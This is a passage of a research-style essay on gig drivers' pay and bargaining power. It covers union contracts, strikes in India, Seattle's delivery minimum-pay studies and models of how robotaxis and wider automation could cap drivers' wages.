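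The accounts of the Victoria campaign describe signatures and negotiation, but no strike. The Maple's *Uber Drivers Have Won a Contract for the First Time in Canada* credits changes in the province's labor law with making the union drive possible. An earlier attempt in Toronto partly supports that view. About 300 Uber drivers signed cards there in 2018, but Uber successfully argued that the union fell short of the 40% it needed to hold a vote. Uber needed drivers in both cities, but in Victoria the union had a newer law behind it and a much smaller workforce to sign up.

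British Columbia's law also sets a minimum wage for drivers, currently C$21.43 an hour, and Uber has to make up the difference when they earn less. Amninder Singh, who helped negotiate the contract, told Phan Nay that many drivers used to make about C$30 an hour and saw their pay fall to the minimum after the rules came in. If he is right, Uber began aiming to pay only the minimum. The province's labor minister replied that many drivers had reported earning less than the minimum wage before the rules, once they counted their time and vehicle costs. Neither claim comes with data on what drivers earned before and after.

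Mexico gives a clearer example of a victory that shrank when officials worked out the details. In 2024 it recognized app-based workers as employees, with access to social security, profit-sharing and housing credit. But the rules exclude 48% of the earnings of someone delivering by car, to allow for fuel and other costs, so that person has to make about 19,000 pesos a month, roughly twice the minimum wage, to qualify. Only about 10% of app workers earn enough. Shaira Garduño Tovar, a motorcycle courier and union official, told Labor Notes that she would need about 14,000 pesos but makes 7,000 to 8,000. Her union blames lobbying by the platforms and employers' groups for the exclusion.

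Transport unions also campaigned for more than eight years for an international treaty on platform work, according to ITF's *Historic victory for platform workers*, a statement from their international federation. On June 12, 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted the treaty by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) explains that platforms will have to disclose automated decisions and give workers a way to have a human review them. Those duties bind only in countries that ratify the treaty and write it into their own law. The American government voted against it, and India's abstained.

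According to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*, the treaty doesn't presume that platform workers are employees, though some people had expected it to. It takes effect in a country 12 months after ratification, provided at least two countries have ratified it, so no driver had gained anything enforceable from it by October 2026.

### Strikes that bring in the government

Strikes played a more visible part in India than in the laws and contracts above, which came mainly from votes, lobbying and signatures. Indian couriers struck in December 2025 for better pay and an end to the promise of ten-minute delivery, which they said pushed them to take risks in traffic. On January 13, 2026, Blinkit dropped the promise from its advertising after the labor ministry stepped in, according to ThePrint's *Blinkit drops 10-minute delivery claim after Labour Min intervenes* (2026).

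The platform gave way two weeks after a record New Year's Eve, so it probably wasn't responding to lost orders. The strikes may have mattered because they drew attention to the couriers' safety. A member of parliament had already called for a ban on ten-minute delivery in December, and the minister met the companies while the issue was still in the news. The couriers also got less than they had asked for. Upadhyay found in *Blinkit removes 10 min delivery branding after govt intervention* that Blinkit replaced its slogan but still showed delivery times as short as eight minutes in some places.

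India's new national labor codes recognize gig workers and extend social security to them. But Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Between recognition and protection* argues that the codes leave wage security and collective rights "largely unaddressed".

The southern state of Telangana offers the best recent evidence that withholding labor can move a government. On March 30, 2026, its legislature passed a law to set up a welfare fund for gig workers, paid for by a 1 to 2% levy on transactions (The Siasat Daily, *Telangana passes bill mandating welfare for gig workers*). On July 22 the state's main gig workers' union held a flash strike and claimed that more than 390,000 people took part. It and other unions then announced an indefinite strike from August 8.

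Officials moved quickly as that date approached. By August 3 the state had finished the guidelines for carrying out the welfare law, and Deccan Chronicle's *State Govt Finalises Guidelines For Gig Workers Welfare Act* (2026) connected the timing to mounting union pressure. On August 6 the government called the platforms to an emergency meeting. The next day the labor minister promised to speed up the rules and take the unions' other demands to the chief minister, and the unions put off the strike for ten days, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana gig workers defer strike by 10 days after govt assurance*.

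Unions of auto-rickshaw, cab and school drivers in Telangana were due to start another strike at midnight on August 23. They called it off after the government agreed in principle to revise fares that had not changed since 2012 and to set up a state-run competitor to the ride-hailing apps. South First's *Telangana auto, cab strike called off after talks* (2026) reported that the two sides would settle the details in September.

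The threat of a strike seems to have brought officials into talks within days, after fares had been frozen for fourteen years. The legislature had approved the welfare fund almost four months before the July strike, so the strikers can claim at most to have sped it up. The drivers had also won promises about fares, but not yet higher pay. A government has two reasons to listen when several hundred thousand drivers threaten to stop work, because people need to get around the city and because the drivers can vote. Robotaxis could remove the first reason but not the second, and the events in Telangana don't show how much the government would have offered for the votes alone.

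## Why can a workforce be indispensable when each worker is replaceable?

A ride-hailing company can depend on its drivers as a group and still be able to replace any one of them. Imagine a town where 1,000 drivers have the app open one afternoon and passengers keep 600 of them busy. If one driver logs off, one of the 400 who are waiting takes her next job, and the passenger perhaps waits a minute longer. The company would have nothing to sell if all 1,000 logged off, so it would pay a great deal to keep them all, but it would pay almost nothing to keep any particular driver. Unless drivers can act together, their pay depends on how easily the company can replace each of them.

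### Why drivers end up waiting

A taxi firm that paid its drivers by the hour would stop hiring once drivers were sitting idle, because it would still have to pay them. A gig platform pays mainly for completed tasks, so an extra driver costs it very little. In most places, anyone with a suitable vehicle who passes the checks can start and then work as much or as little as they like, which economists call free entry.

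The company also benefits when drivers wait, because the more drivers are free, the closer the nearest one is likely to be to a passenger. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) point out in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* that a market in which every driver was always busy would be a disaster, since passengers would have to wait for someone to finish. A fire department needs idle firefighters for much the same reason but, unlike the company, pays them while they wait.

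The surplus of workers can be very large. Sigg and colleagues cite research that found 200 to 650 drivers competing for fewer than 75 ride-hailing jobs in a large Asian city. They also cite an estimate of roughly 90% oversupply on the freelance site Upwork.

Seattle has unusually full figures on how waiting affects pay because the city requires delivery companies to hand over their records. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026), companies paid workers an average of $30.12 for each hour spent on tasks, after mileage costs and before tips. That came to $15.98 for each hour online, once unpaid waiting and further expenses were included.

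The same records cover 92,801 people who did at least some of this work over eighteen months, but only about 35,000 of them worked in an average quarter. A courier who quits in disgust leaves a workforce that other people are constantly joining.

### The arithmetic of refusing a bad offer

Two DoorDash drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started the #DeclineNow campaign in 2019 to try to get around this problem. They believed that when a driver declined an order, the app offered it to someone else for slightly more, perhaps 25 cents more. A driver who declined alone would only raise another driver's pay slightly. But if most drivers declined everything below $7, the pay for a bad order should rise until someone got $7 for it.

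Sigg and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model. An order starts at a base pay of r, and the app offers it to a randomly chosen available driver. Some drivers accept any order, while those in the campaign refuse until the pay reaches a threshold, t. Each refusal raises the pay by d, and the app again picks an available driver at random. Drivers can therefore refuse an order at most Z = (t − r)/d times.

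Suppose a constant share q of the free drivers are refusers. The order gains its first increment if the first driver refuses, which has probability q. It gains another if the next driver refuses as well, which has probability q^2 overall, and so on up to Z refusals. The expected pay for the order is:

r + d(q + q^2 + ... + q^Z)

With a base pay of $4, an increment of $0.25 per refusal and a threshold of $7, drivers can refuse an order at most 12 times. The expected pay is about $4.25 if half the free drivers refuse and about $5.61 if 90% do.

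The single value of r and the constant q are simplifications. Real orders start at many prices, and DoorDash's minimum was $2. The share of refusers also changes from minute to minute, because drivers who accept everything are soon out delivering, which leaves a higher share of refusers among the drivers still available. Sigg and colleagues let q vary in their full model.

Even the smaller raise matters to a driver who keeps so little of her pay. Sigg and colleagues assume that a low-paying order involves six miles of driving at a cost of 60 cents a mile, so a driver paid $4 keeps 40 cents. At $4.25 she keeps 65 cents, and at $5.61 she keeps $2.01.

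But most of the orders go to drivers who refuse nothing. A refuser gets an order only if 12 refusals raise its pay to $7 and the thirteenth offer also goes to a refuser, which has probability q^13. When half the free drivers refuse, that happens about once in 8,000 orders. When 90% refuse, it happens about once in four. The 10% who accept anything would then deliver about 75 of every 100 orders, at an average of $5.14, and the other 90% would share the remaining 25 at $7 each. Varying q makes this less extreme, but drivers would still be tempted to let others do the refusing.

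### Free-riding depends on how many drivers there are

The strength of that temptation depends on the degree of oversupply, which Sigg and colleagues define as the number of drivers divided by the number needed to keep up with orders. In their simulations, one order arrives every minute and takes 30 minutes to deliver, so 30 drivers are enough.

If there are 30 drivers or fewer, they don't compete for orders. A driver who finishes a delivery is the only one free, so if she refuses an order, the app has to offer her more. She can hold out for $7 alone, without a campaign. At two deliveries an hour, she keeps $6.80 an hour after driving costs, while a driver who accepts every $4 order keeps 80 cents.

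With more than 30 drivers, those who accept every order start to benefit from others' refusals. This free-riding weakens the campaign more as the surplus of drivers grows. Once 30 drivers accept every order, they can in principle deliver all of them, so refusers can be sure of getting work only if fewer than 30 drivers do so. That means more than half the drivers must join the campaign in a pool of 60, and more than four-fifths in a pool of 150, where refusing may pay less than accepting even if that many join.

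Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver always gains from the campaign, regardless of how many drivers there are or how few refuse. But each driver may still do best by staying out of it, so workers in this position could fail to get higher pay even if they all want it and understand exactly how to get it.

The researchers suggest that organized drivers could work in shifts, so that fewer of them compete at any one time. This also leaves fewer drivers on the road refusing low offers, which weakens the campaign, but in the simulations the benefit outweighed the loss when enough drivers took part. The larger the total number of drivers, the more had to take part. The model keeps that total fixed, but on a real platform newcomers could fill the hours that organized drivers had agreed to leave empty. One member of a #DeclineNow Facebook group told the researchers that companies "intentionally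 keep rotating in new people" who don't know any better than to accept low offers.

Drivers in such a group ran their own experiment. Those who accepted every order grossed $12.41 an hour, and those who declined the low-paying ones grossed $21.15. A driver can earn more by taking the best orders and leaving the worst to others, but drivers can't all do this at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the campaign raised pay in general.

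### Seattle doubles base pay

A legal minimum pay rate for each task removes the free-riding problem, because no driver can undercut the others by accepting less. It doesn't stop more people from signing up.

On January 13, 2024, Seattle began requiring delivery apps to pay at least 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile for each task, or $5 if that was more. An, Garin and Kovak (2025) studied the effect in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, using records from Gridwise, an app that drivers use to track their earnings across platforms. The records cover 5,930 delivery and ride-hailing workers in Washington State from August 2023 to July 2024.

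The study compares couriers who had mostly worked in Seattle with couriers who had worked elsewhere in the state, where no such minimum applied. The two groups' earnings had followed similar trends before the law, so if they diverged afterwards, the law was the likely reason. The main results concern regular couriers, who had made more than about 20 deliveries a month. The Seattle group had 377 of them.

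After a law took effect in Seattle, average base pay per delivery there rose from $5.37 to $12.52, while base pay in the rest of the state hardly changed. Regular couriers earned more in the first month, but after that their monthly earnings returned to what they would have been without the law.

Tips fell immediately, which offset more than a third of the increase in base pay per delivery. Uber Eats and Instacart had stopped letting Seattle customers tip at checkout, and several apps had added a fee of about $5 to orders. From the second month, the regular couriers also had less work. Over the whole period after the law, they completed an average of about 26% fewer deliveries a month.

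The couriers don't seem to have gained free time in exchange. An and colleagues found no clear fall in the hours couriers spent on the apps, although their estimates are imprecise. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the researchers could measure the gaps between tasks, couriers waited about five minutes longer for the next job and drove roughly a quarter of a mile further to it. The share of their time spent on paid deliveries fell by 11 percentage points.

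An and colleagues explain this with a model of free entry. When each delivery pays more, people keep joining until longer waits between jobs bring expected earnings back down to what they could get elsewhere. In ordinary employment, a minimum wage set too high leaves some people employed at the higher wage and others without work. On a delivery app everyone can stay logged in, so when there is too little work, each courier waits longer between jobs.

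Within three months, couriers who had started after the law took effect were making most of the Seattle deliveries in the data. Elsewhere in the state, established couriers still made twice as many deliveries as newcomers. That fits the explanation, but it doesn't quite prove that newcomers rushed to Seattle, because their deliveries grew at nearly the same rate in both places relative to each market's earlier size. Newcomers gained a larger share in Seattle because established couriers lost so much work there.

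Even with fewer deliveries, the regular couriers' monthly base pay went up, so their total earnings would have risen if tips per delivery had not fallen. An and colleagues raise the possibility that companies restricted tipping partly to turn drivers against the law. If so, the law's long-run effect on couriers might be better than its effect in the first six months.

### The argument over the Seattle numbers

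City officials dispute the study. They told GeekWire that the Gridwise sample leans toward heavier users and covers about 4% of the workers in the city's data. DoorDash agrees with the study and says its Seattle drivers earned over 20% less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023.

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards compares its figure of $15.98 an hour with an outside estimate that workers made as little as $3.17 before the law. The two figures come from different sources, and the $15.98 leaves out tips, which had made up as much as 48.8% of earnings, so it doesn't reflect what couriers lost when tipping fell. With tips and bonuses, the figure is $19.98.

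The city also reports that weekly deliveries grew by 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Both periods fall after the law took effect, so deliveries could have dropped in early 2024 and then partly recovered. The number of active courier accounts grew by 12.9%, so the average account had about 9% fewer deliveries a week. Some of the added accounts may belong to couriers who joined a second app, since the number of individual couriers rose by only 2.8% from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025.

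Hourly pay for time online still rose from $15.29 to $16.29, which counts against the idea that new couriers kept driving pay down after the first few months. The study by An and colleagues is better evidence of what the law changed, because it includes a period before the law and a comparison group. But its evidence is limited to regular couriers over about six months. The occasional couriers in its sample had no clear loss of work, and their small gain in monthly earnings was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

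### Uber raises its fares

Uber's price changes provide a longer record of the same process. Hall and colleagues followed 36 American cities for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its base fares several times in each city, on dates that varied between cities, so the researchers could compare cities where fares had just changed with cities where they hadn't.

Drivers' hourly earnings rose right after a fare increase but returned to about their old level within roughly eight weeks. In the long run, a 10% increase in the base fare raised gross hourly earnings by only 0.7%, an estimate that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The main reason was that drivers spent about 7% less of their working time carrying passengers.

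If a driver carries passengers for 30 minutes of every hour and earns $30 an hour, a 10% fare increase raises her earnings to $33. Then other drivers work more hours and passengers take fewer rides, so she is busy for only 28 minutes. Surge prices also fall by about 2%, because the app runs short of cars less often. She again earns about $30 an hour, but spends two more minutes of it waiting.

Much of the additional driving came from existing drivers working longer hours, so closing the app to new drivers would have stopped only part of the adjustment. A 10% fare increase also shortened passengers' waits by about 6%.

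Two of the three researchers worked for Uber and owned shares in it. Their results imply that cutting fares doesn't hurt drivers' hourly earnings for long, a conclusion that suited Uber, which had cut fares steeply in many cities. But the Seattle study found a similar pattern with data from outside Uber. In Hall and colleagues' model, fares still matter to drivers, and their choice to work more hours at higher fares is a sign that they were better off.

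### How readily drivers leave

If drivers quit as soon as pay fell, a platform would have to be careful about cutting it. Economists measure how strongly workers respond to pay with the elasticity of labor supply, the percentage by which hours change when pay changes by 1%. An elasticity of 2 means that a 10% pay cut reduces the hours a company's drivers work by about 20%.

In an experiment, Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2017) offered Uber drivers in Boston a virtual lease, under which a driver paid a fixed sum and Uber gave up its usual share of each fare. They estimated an elasticity of around 1.2, meaning that drivers work about 12% more when pay is temporarily 10% higher. This estimate measures how far drivers move their hours toward better-paid weeks, so it doesn't show how many would leave for good after a permanent pay cut.

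In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen also used randomized pay offers to Uber drivers, and compared drivers who could work for a competitor with those who could not. Access to one rival platform nearly doubled the elasticity of the hours drivers supplied to Uber.

They translate this into a markdown, the gap between what a worker's labor is worth to a company and what the company pays. The standard formula for the markdown is 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity, so a company can hold back more when workers are less ready to leave. The implied markdown was 68% without a rival and about 50% with one, which correspond to elasticities of roughly 0.5 and 1. These percentages describe what a company with that much power over its drivers could keep, not what Uber did keep.

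Fisher models Uber using public data and estimates that its power over the labor market reduces drivers' earnings by 15%, a much lower figure. His model accounts for drivers using several apps and for platforms taking a commission instead of setting a wage. He concludes that capping the commission would help drivers, while a minimum wage that covers only the time spent on jobs, like Seattle's, would probably harm them. The estimates indicate that Uber has some power over the labor market, but they differ too much to establish how much.

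*Labor Market Equilibration*, an earlier version of the fare study by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, describes the supply of drivers across the whole market as "highly elastic". Drivers can leave easily, which stops pay from falling far below what they could earn elsewhere, but new drivers can also join easily, which stops it from rising far above that. Their pay therefore depends heavily on the rest of the job market. If warehouses and restaurants stopped hiring, more people would turn to driving, and each driver would wait longer for a fare. Drivers would earn less even though the company needed them for as many trips as before.

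### Low pay and necessity

The economy may depend on drivers even if each clears only $6 an hour. Their pay reflects how easily the company can find one more driver, but whether they are necessary depends on what would happen if they left and nobody replaced them. In the imaginary town with 1,000 drivers, the company could pay very little and still be unable to complete a single trip without them.

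The 400 waiting drivers are unnecessary up to a point, although they do shorten passengers' waits. There is a surplus because anyone can join and the company doesn't pay drivers to wait. If the town limited the number of drivers, as many cities traditionally did with taxis, the company would serve the same passengers with the same cars and software, but drivers would have a much better chance of bargaining for higher pay. An and colleagues argue that pay rules for delivery work are unlikely to raise earnings much without a similar limit on entry, which would also take away some of the flexibility that draws people to the work. Once machines can do the job, they may limit pay even when drivers are scarce, but an oversupply of drivers can keep pay low without any machines.

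How pay changes when drivers leave is more informative than how high it is. If too many drivers are competing, pay should recover when some leave, as it did in 2021 when Uber spent heavily on bonuses to get American drivers back. If the company has found another way to supply the trips, drivers can leave without pay recovering.

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies look after people because they rely on them. Relying on workers as a group gives a company a reason to keep enough of them coming back, but little reason to treat any one of them well unless replacements are scarce, workers can act together or the law requires it. A café that needs baristas, for example, needn't pay them much if a hundred people apply for every opening. Low pay on gig platforms is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when human labor becomes unnecessary, because most of these workers are badly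 paid while the platforms still depend on them.

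## What happens to pay and bargaining power when a machine can do the job?

If a robotaxi could make a trip, a platform will not pay a driver more than the robotaxi would cost. Drivers keep some bargaining power where robotaxis are scarce or cannot operate, though they will probably lose it first in quiet hours and last at rush hour. The threat of robotaxis may also lower pay before any arrive.

### The price of one ride

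Suppose a passenger will pay $20 for a trip, and the driver won't take it for less than $8. If the platform has no other way to serve the passenger, it could pay the driver any amount between $8 and $20, and both the platform and the driver would be better off than without the trip. If they split the difference, the driver gets $14.

Suppose a robotaxi can make the same trip for $10. The platform then has no reason to pay the driver more than $10. In general, her pay for the trip can't stay above the machine's cost for long. If that cost falls below $8, the least she will accept, she turns down the trip and the robotaxi takes the passenger.

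The ceiling on drivers' pay disappears when every nearby robotaxi is busy, or when the passenger wants to go somewhere robotaxis can't drive. The platform then has to offer enough to attract a driver, which may still be very little if many drivers are waiting.

The cost of a robotaxi trip depends heavily on how busy the car is. *Shared Roadways, Platforms & Benefits* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026), a report that Lyft helped to fund, points out that a robotaxi company spends heavily on cars and digital maps before its first trip, and comparatively little on each trip after that. A platform with human drivers owns few cars and pays mostly by the trip. A hypothetical robotaxi might cost $180 a day whether or not it moves, plus $4 a trip for charging, cleaning and remote support. Each trip would then cost $10 if the car made 30 trips a day, but $24 if it made only nine.

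A platform deciding whether to buy this car would compare the driver's pay with the $10 per trip. Once it owns the car, it pays the $180 either way, and one more trip costs only $4. So a driver who would accept $8 is cheaper than a new robotaxi but more expensive than one already sitting idle nearby.

The platform may also have to hire robotaxis from another company, and that company's price then caps the driver's pay. A sole supplier could charge just under what drivers cost and keep most of the savings. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, modeled how such arrangements affect fares and found that cheaper robotaxis don't always lower them. Fares can even be higher than without robotaxis if a single company runs all of them on its own app and the supply of drivers responds strongly to pay. As passengers move to the robotaxi app, drivers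 leave the other app, which has to raise fares to keep enough of them.

### How many rides would a strike stop?

A ceiling on pay doesn't tell us how much damage drivers could do by stopping work. One simple measure is strike power, defined here as the share of rides a platform would lose if all its drivers stopped at once. If customers want D rides an hour and the robotaxis can provide K, then

strike power = 1 − K/D

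as long as K is no larger than D. If K is larger, strike power is zero.

Take an invented city where customers want 1,000 rides an hour at peak times and 400 an hour off-peak.

| Rides per hour the robotaxis can provide | Strike power at peak | Strike power off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 70% | 25% |
| 600 | 40% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

Once the fleet can provide 400 rides an hour, drivers have no leverage off-peak, though they could still stop 60% of rides at peak. They lose their peak leverage only when the fleet can provide 1,000 rides an hour. If the city has six peak hours and twelve off-peak hours a day, a one-day strike would stop half of all rides with the smallest fleet and about 22% with the middle one.

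Drivers who depend on quiet hours would lose the most. Truslow and Higgins, in *Executive Summary Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits* (2026), expect competition from robotaxis to fall hardest on the minority who drive full time, assuming that the fleets cover only the demand that lasts all day. Someone who drives only on Friday evenings might hardly notice a fleet of 600 robotaxis. A union in the same city would also want to strike on Friday evenings, because the fleet couldn't meet all the demand then.

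Strike power depends on where and when rides happen. A robotaxi can work only in areas its operator has mapped and prepared. If 200 of the 1,000 peak rides start or end outside those areas, drivers keep a strike power of at least 20%, however many robotaxis the platform buys.

The share of rides lost can also overstate how much a strike would cost the platform. Suppose every fare is $20, a driver gets $14 of it, and a robotaxi the platform already owns costs $4 per trip to run. With the fleet of 600, the platform makes $9,600 per peak hour from robotaxis and $2,400 from the drivers' 400 rides. A strike stops 40% of the rides but takes away only 20% of the combined $12,000. The platform could recover some of that by raising robotaxi fares, since customers would be competing for the remaining rides. But a customer who couldn't get home on Friday may try a rival app and stay with it, which would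 add to the platform's losses after the strike.

### Would a platform buy enough robotaxis for rush hour?

Truslow and Higgins think drivers and robotaxis could share the work long term. A fleet large enough for rush hour would leave many cars parked for most of the day, so a company that wants its cars busy will buy fewer and leave the extra rush-hour trips to drivers. Drivers can cover those trips because they bring their own cars and start work when pay rises. The argument appeals to a platform like Lyft, whose business is matching drivers with passengers, but Lian and van Ryzin also model a fixed robotaxi fleet working alongside a flexible pool of drivers.

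In the invented example, a robotaxi that the platform needed only at rush hour might make nine trips a day, each costing the platform $24. A driver is paid $14 a trip, so the platform would keep her. But if the car's fixed cost halved to $90 a day, each trip would cost $14. Any further fall would give the platform a reason to replace her at rush hour too, even though the car would then sit idle most of the day. How long drivers keep rush-hour work therefore depends on how much an idle car costs the platform.

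*AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing*, a post on the investor blog Platform Aeronaut, disagrees with Truslow and Higgins on this point. Its model looks for the fleet with the highest total profit rather than the one with the busiest cars. In large American cities, that fleet covers 98 to 99% of demand, which takes about 13,600 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area. Human drivers matter mainly while companies are building up their fleets. Once the market is mature, an average ride costs about $12, which is too little to keep human drivers working, since the post estimates that they stop when trips bring in less than $16 to $18. Several of these numbers are guesses. The author chose figures for how customers respond to price partly because they "feel right", and the prices assume that robotaxis become much cheaper to run. The post is useful mainly as a reminder that a profitable fleet can include cars that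 are often idle.

Human drivers and robotaxis might not coexist for long, or at all. Wei, Pedarsani and Coogan (2019), in *Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks*, modeled a platform that sets fares and drivers' pay and can also run robotaxis at a fixed price. In some cases, the platform makes the most money from a mixed fleet. In others, it uses only drivers or only robotaxis, depending on what the robotaxis cost. A small fall in that cost could then push out nearly all the drivers, without a long period in which they still work the rush hour.

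Winning higher pay can also bring robotaxis sooner. If drivers in the example used a rush-hour strike to win $26 a trip, the $24 robotaxi would become the cheaper choice. *Getting Out of Your Own Way* (Castro and Frazelle, 2024) shows how this can happen in a game-theoretic model, in which each side acts on what it expects the other to do. Raising pay normally brings more drivers onto the road, but here it can also lead the platform to buy more robotaxis. Drivers then get fewer passengers, and fewer people end up driving. Even a union that could stop every ride might therefore have to worry that the platform would respond to a raise by buying robotaxis.

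### When drivers leave too soon

A platform could also drive away the workers it still needs while it builds a driverless fleet. It has good reason to want to stop paying them, since Uber paid drivers and couriers $20.8 billion, including tips, in the second quarter of 2025 alone. *Uber's Conundrum*, in UCLA Anderson Review, describes a working paper in which Castro, Gao and Martin simulated this transition in New York City.

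The researchers start with 1.1 million passenger trips taken between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. In their simulation, a dispatcher sends the nearest car to each request. They vary the number of robotaxis and predict how drivers will respond.

With 13,000 human-driven cars and no robotaxis, 93% of people who request a ride get one. When robotaxis arrive, the platform tends to give them the work first, since it has already paid for them. Drivers earn less, and some quit before there are enough robotaxis to replace them. Once service falls below a certain level, the platform starts favoring drivers again to slow their departure until its robotaxi fleet is large enough. Eventually it uses only robotaxis. With 9,000 robotaxis and no drivers, 84% of requests succeed.

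Service falls much more in some neighborhoods than in others, because the platform sends its robotaxis where demand is highest. It falls by about 5% in Times Square and by 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. The average wait rises by about a minute in Times Square but by 20 minutes in some suburbs. The researchers assumed that customers give up after 20 minutes, so it becomes very hard to get a car at all in those suburbs.

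Drivers in the simulation regain some leverage halfway through the transition by quitting. They don't need a union, because the platform can see that it is running short of cars. This leverage lasts only until enough robotaxis arrive. The platform then does without drivers, even though more customers go unserved than at the start. A passenger in Stapleton may badly need a driver whom the platform no longer considers worth paying, but strike power can't measure leverage over rides the platform is willing to lose.

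The result shows that customers' need for more rides won't necessarily keep drivers employed, but it doesn't rule out the lasting partnership that Truslow and Higgins expect. The simulated hours are around midday, which leaves out the morning rush and Friday night, when flexible drivers should be worth the most to a platform.

### What platforms gain from having drivers

*Evolution of Ride Services*, by Noh, Tunca and Xu, models competition between a platform like Uber, whose human drivers own their cars, and a company like Waymo, which owns a robotaxi fleet. In the model, the platform ends up with more customers and higher profits in many larger markets, even if its rides cost more to provide.

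Maryland Smith's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026), a news release from the university where Tunca and Xu teach, gives two reasons. A platform can quickly put more cars on the road by leaving drivers a larger share of each fare, whereas a robotaxi company has to buy more cars. The platform can also survive a price war more easily. If fares fall, it earns less from each ride but has no expensive fleet to pay for, while the robotaxi company has already bought its cars and may lose a great deal. Tunca's example is General Motors, which gave up its Cruise robotaxi business after rising costs and technical and regulatory trouble.

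Passengers might not gain much from the competition either. A new robotaxi company may cut fares to attract them, and the platform then has to match its prices. Lower fares bring more ride requests, so waits get longer, and the total number of cars may even fall after the robotaxis arrive.

According to the release, the platform has the advantage as long as robotaxi companies don't achieve very large cost savings. They hadn't by June 2026, when their rides usually cost more than Uber's. But the savings could come later, and Tunca says only that the platform has the advantage "for now".

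Drivers may not benefit even if their platform wins. Part of the platform's strength in a price war is that drivers have paid for the cars and bear much of the risk. When a driver's pay is a share of the fare, a cut from $20 to $15 reduces her income as well as the platform's, and she still has to make her car payments. Noh and colleagues study a contest between a company with drivers and a company with robotaxis. But Uber already offers both in some cities, so it could beat Waymo and still give most of its rides to robotaxis.

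### Lower pay before any robotaxi arrives

The driver in the first example can lose pay before the platform owns any robotaxis. Suppose the platform could buy robotaxis that would make her trip for $10. It would then pay her at most $10, because it could buy them if she insisted on more. Splitting the difference between $10 and the $8 she would accept gives her $9 instead of $14.

Economists write this kind of bargain as a formula. If b is the least the driver will accept, c is the cost of the machine, and β is the share of the gains that she can bargain for, her pay is

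b + β(c − b)

as long as c is at least b and no more than the ride is worth. With b at $8, c at $10 and β at one half, she gets $9. A stronger union might raise β to 0.9, but that would bring her only to $9.80. Once the machine costs nearly as little as the driver would accept, there is hardly anything left to bargain over.

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, build a similar mechanism into a model of the American economy. An employer with an unfilled job first learns what it would cost to automate the work. If the cost is low enough, the employer installs a robot. Otherwise it looks for a worker, and the two bargain over the wage. The employer can walk away more easily if it may be able to automate the job later, which holds down wages even for workers whom no robot replaces.

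The threat of automation is strongest in a boom, when workers are hard to find and could normally demand more. An earlier version of the study, Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?* (2021), shows how large the effect might be. In American data from 1985 to 2018, the number of job openings per unemployed person varied about 37 times as much as real wages. The paper's model reproduces that ratio when it includes automation, but gives a ratio of only about 9 when it doesn't. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't observe any negotiations and economists have other explanations for why wages move so little.

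In their model, the option to automate also helps workers in one way. It makes an unfilled job more valuable, so employers create more jobs, and some of these go to people. By the same reasoning, a ride company might open in a small town with human drivers because it hopes to replace them with robotaxis later. Those drivers would have work for a while.

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) looked for the effect of the threat of automation on wages by combining an American survey of workers with a ranking of how easily machines could do each occupation. Arnoud found that the threat lowered pay in occupations that looked easier to automate, and that experience in those occupations added less to pay. The difference was larger where unions were stronger, perhaps because workers there had won more and so had more to lose. But the ranking reflects someone's judgment about what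 machines can do, and occupations that look easy to automate may also differ in other ways that affect pay.

In Germany, unions seem to have offered some protection. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that workers at an average manufacturer received 79 cents of each additional euro their work produced. In parts of eastern Germany where unions were weaker, greater exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs. Byambasuren measured exposure from the robots in each region's industries, so the study covers places where employers were already installing them. Unions may win higher pay that automation later threatens, while also limiting how far employers can use their power over workers.

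All this research concerns employees, mainly outside transport. Uber drivers don't usually negotiate their pay, so the threat of replacement would have to affect it through the offers Uber's software makes, or through bargaining with a union such as the ones in Victoria and Massachusetts. A platform with few driverless cars can't credibly threaten to replace drivers everywhere, but it could tell drivers in one city that a fleet is coming before their next contract ends.

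### Wages that rise before they collapse

So far we have fixed b, the least a driver will accept, at $8. In practice b depends on what other jobs pay, and AI could change that too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages across an economy as machines take over more of its work. In several of their scenarios, wages rise and then collapse.

In one economic model, all work consists of small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one makes the others less useful. For example, a restaurant whose machines cook twice as many meals gains little unless someone delivers the food. Couriers therefore become more valuable when machines take over the cooking, so automation can raise wages.

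Automation also crowds people into the tasks that machines can't yet do. At first, the productivity gain raises wages more than the crowding lowers them, but later the crowding has the larger effect. In one of the paper's illustrations, where the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall at around 83%, and drop by about 85% in total. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, a person earns no more than a machine doing the same work. The ceiling from the robotaxi example then applies to every job in the economy, even though some tasks still require people.

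This illustration keeps the amount of capital fixed. In a real economy, people invest in more machines, which raises wages by making human labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and they simulate four versions of it:

- In the "business-as-usual" version, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and never reach the last of them. Wages keep rising along with output, which grows by about 2% a year.
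- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If machines need only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
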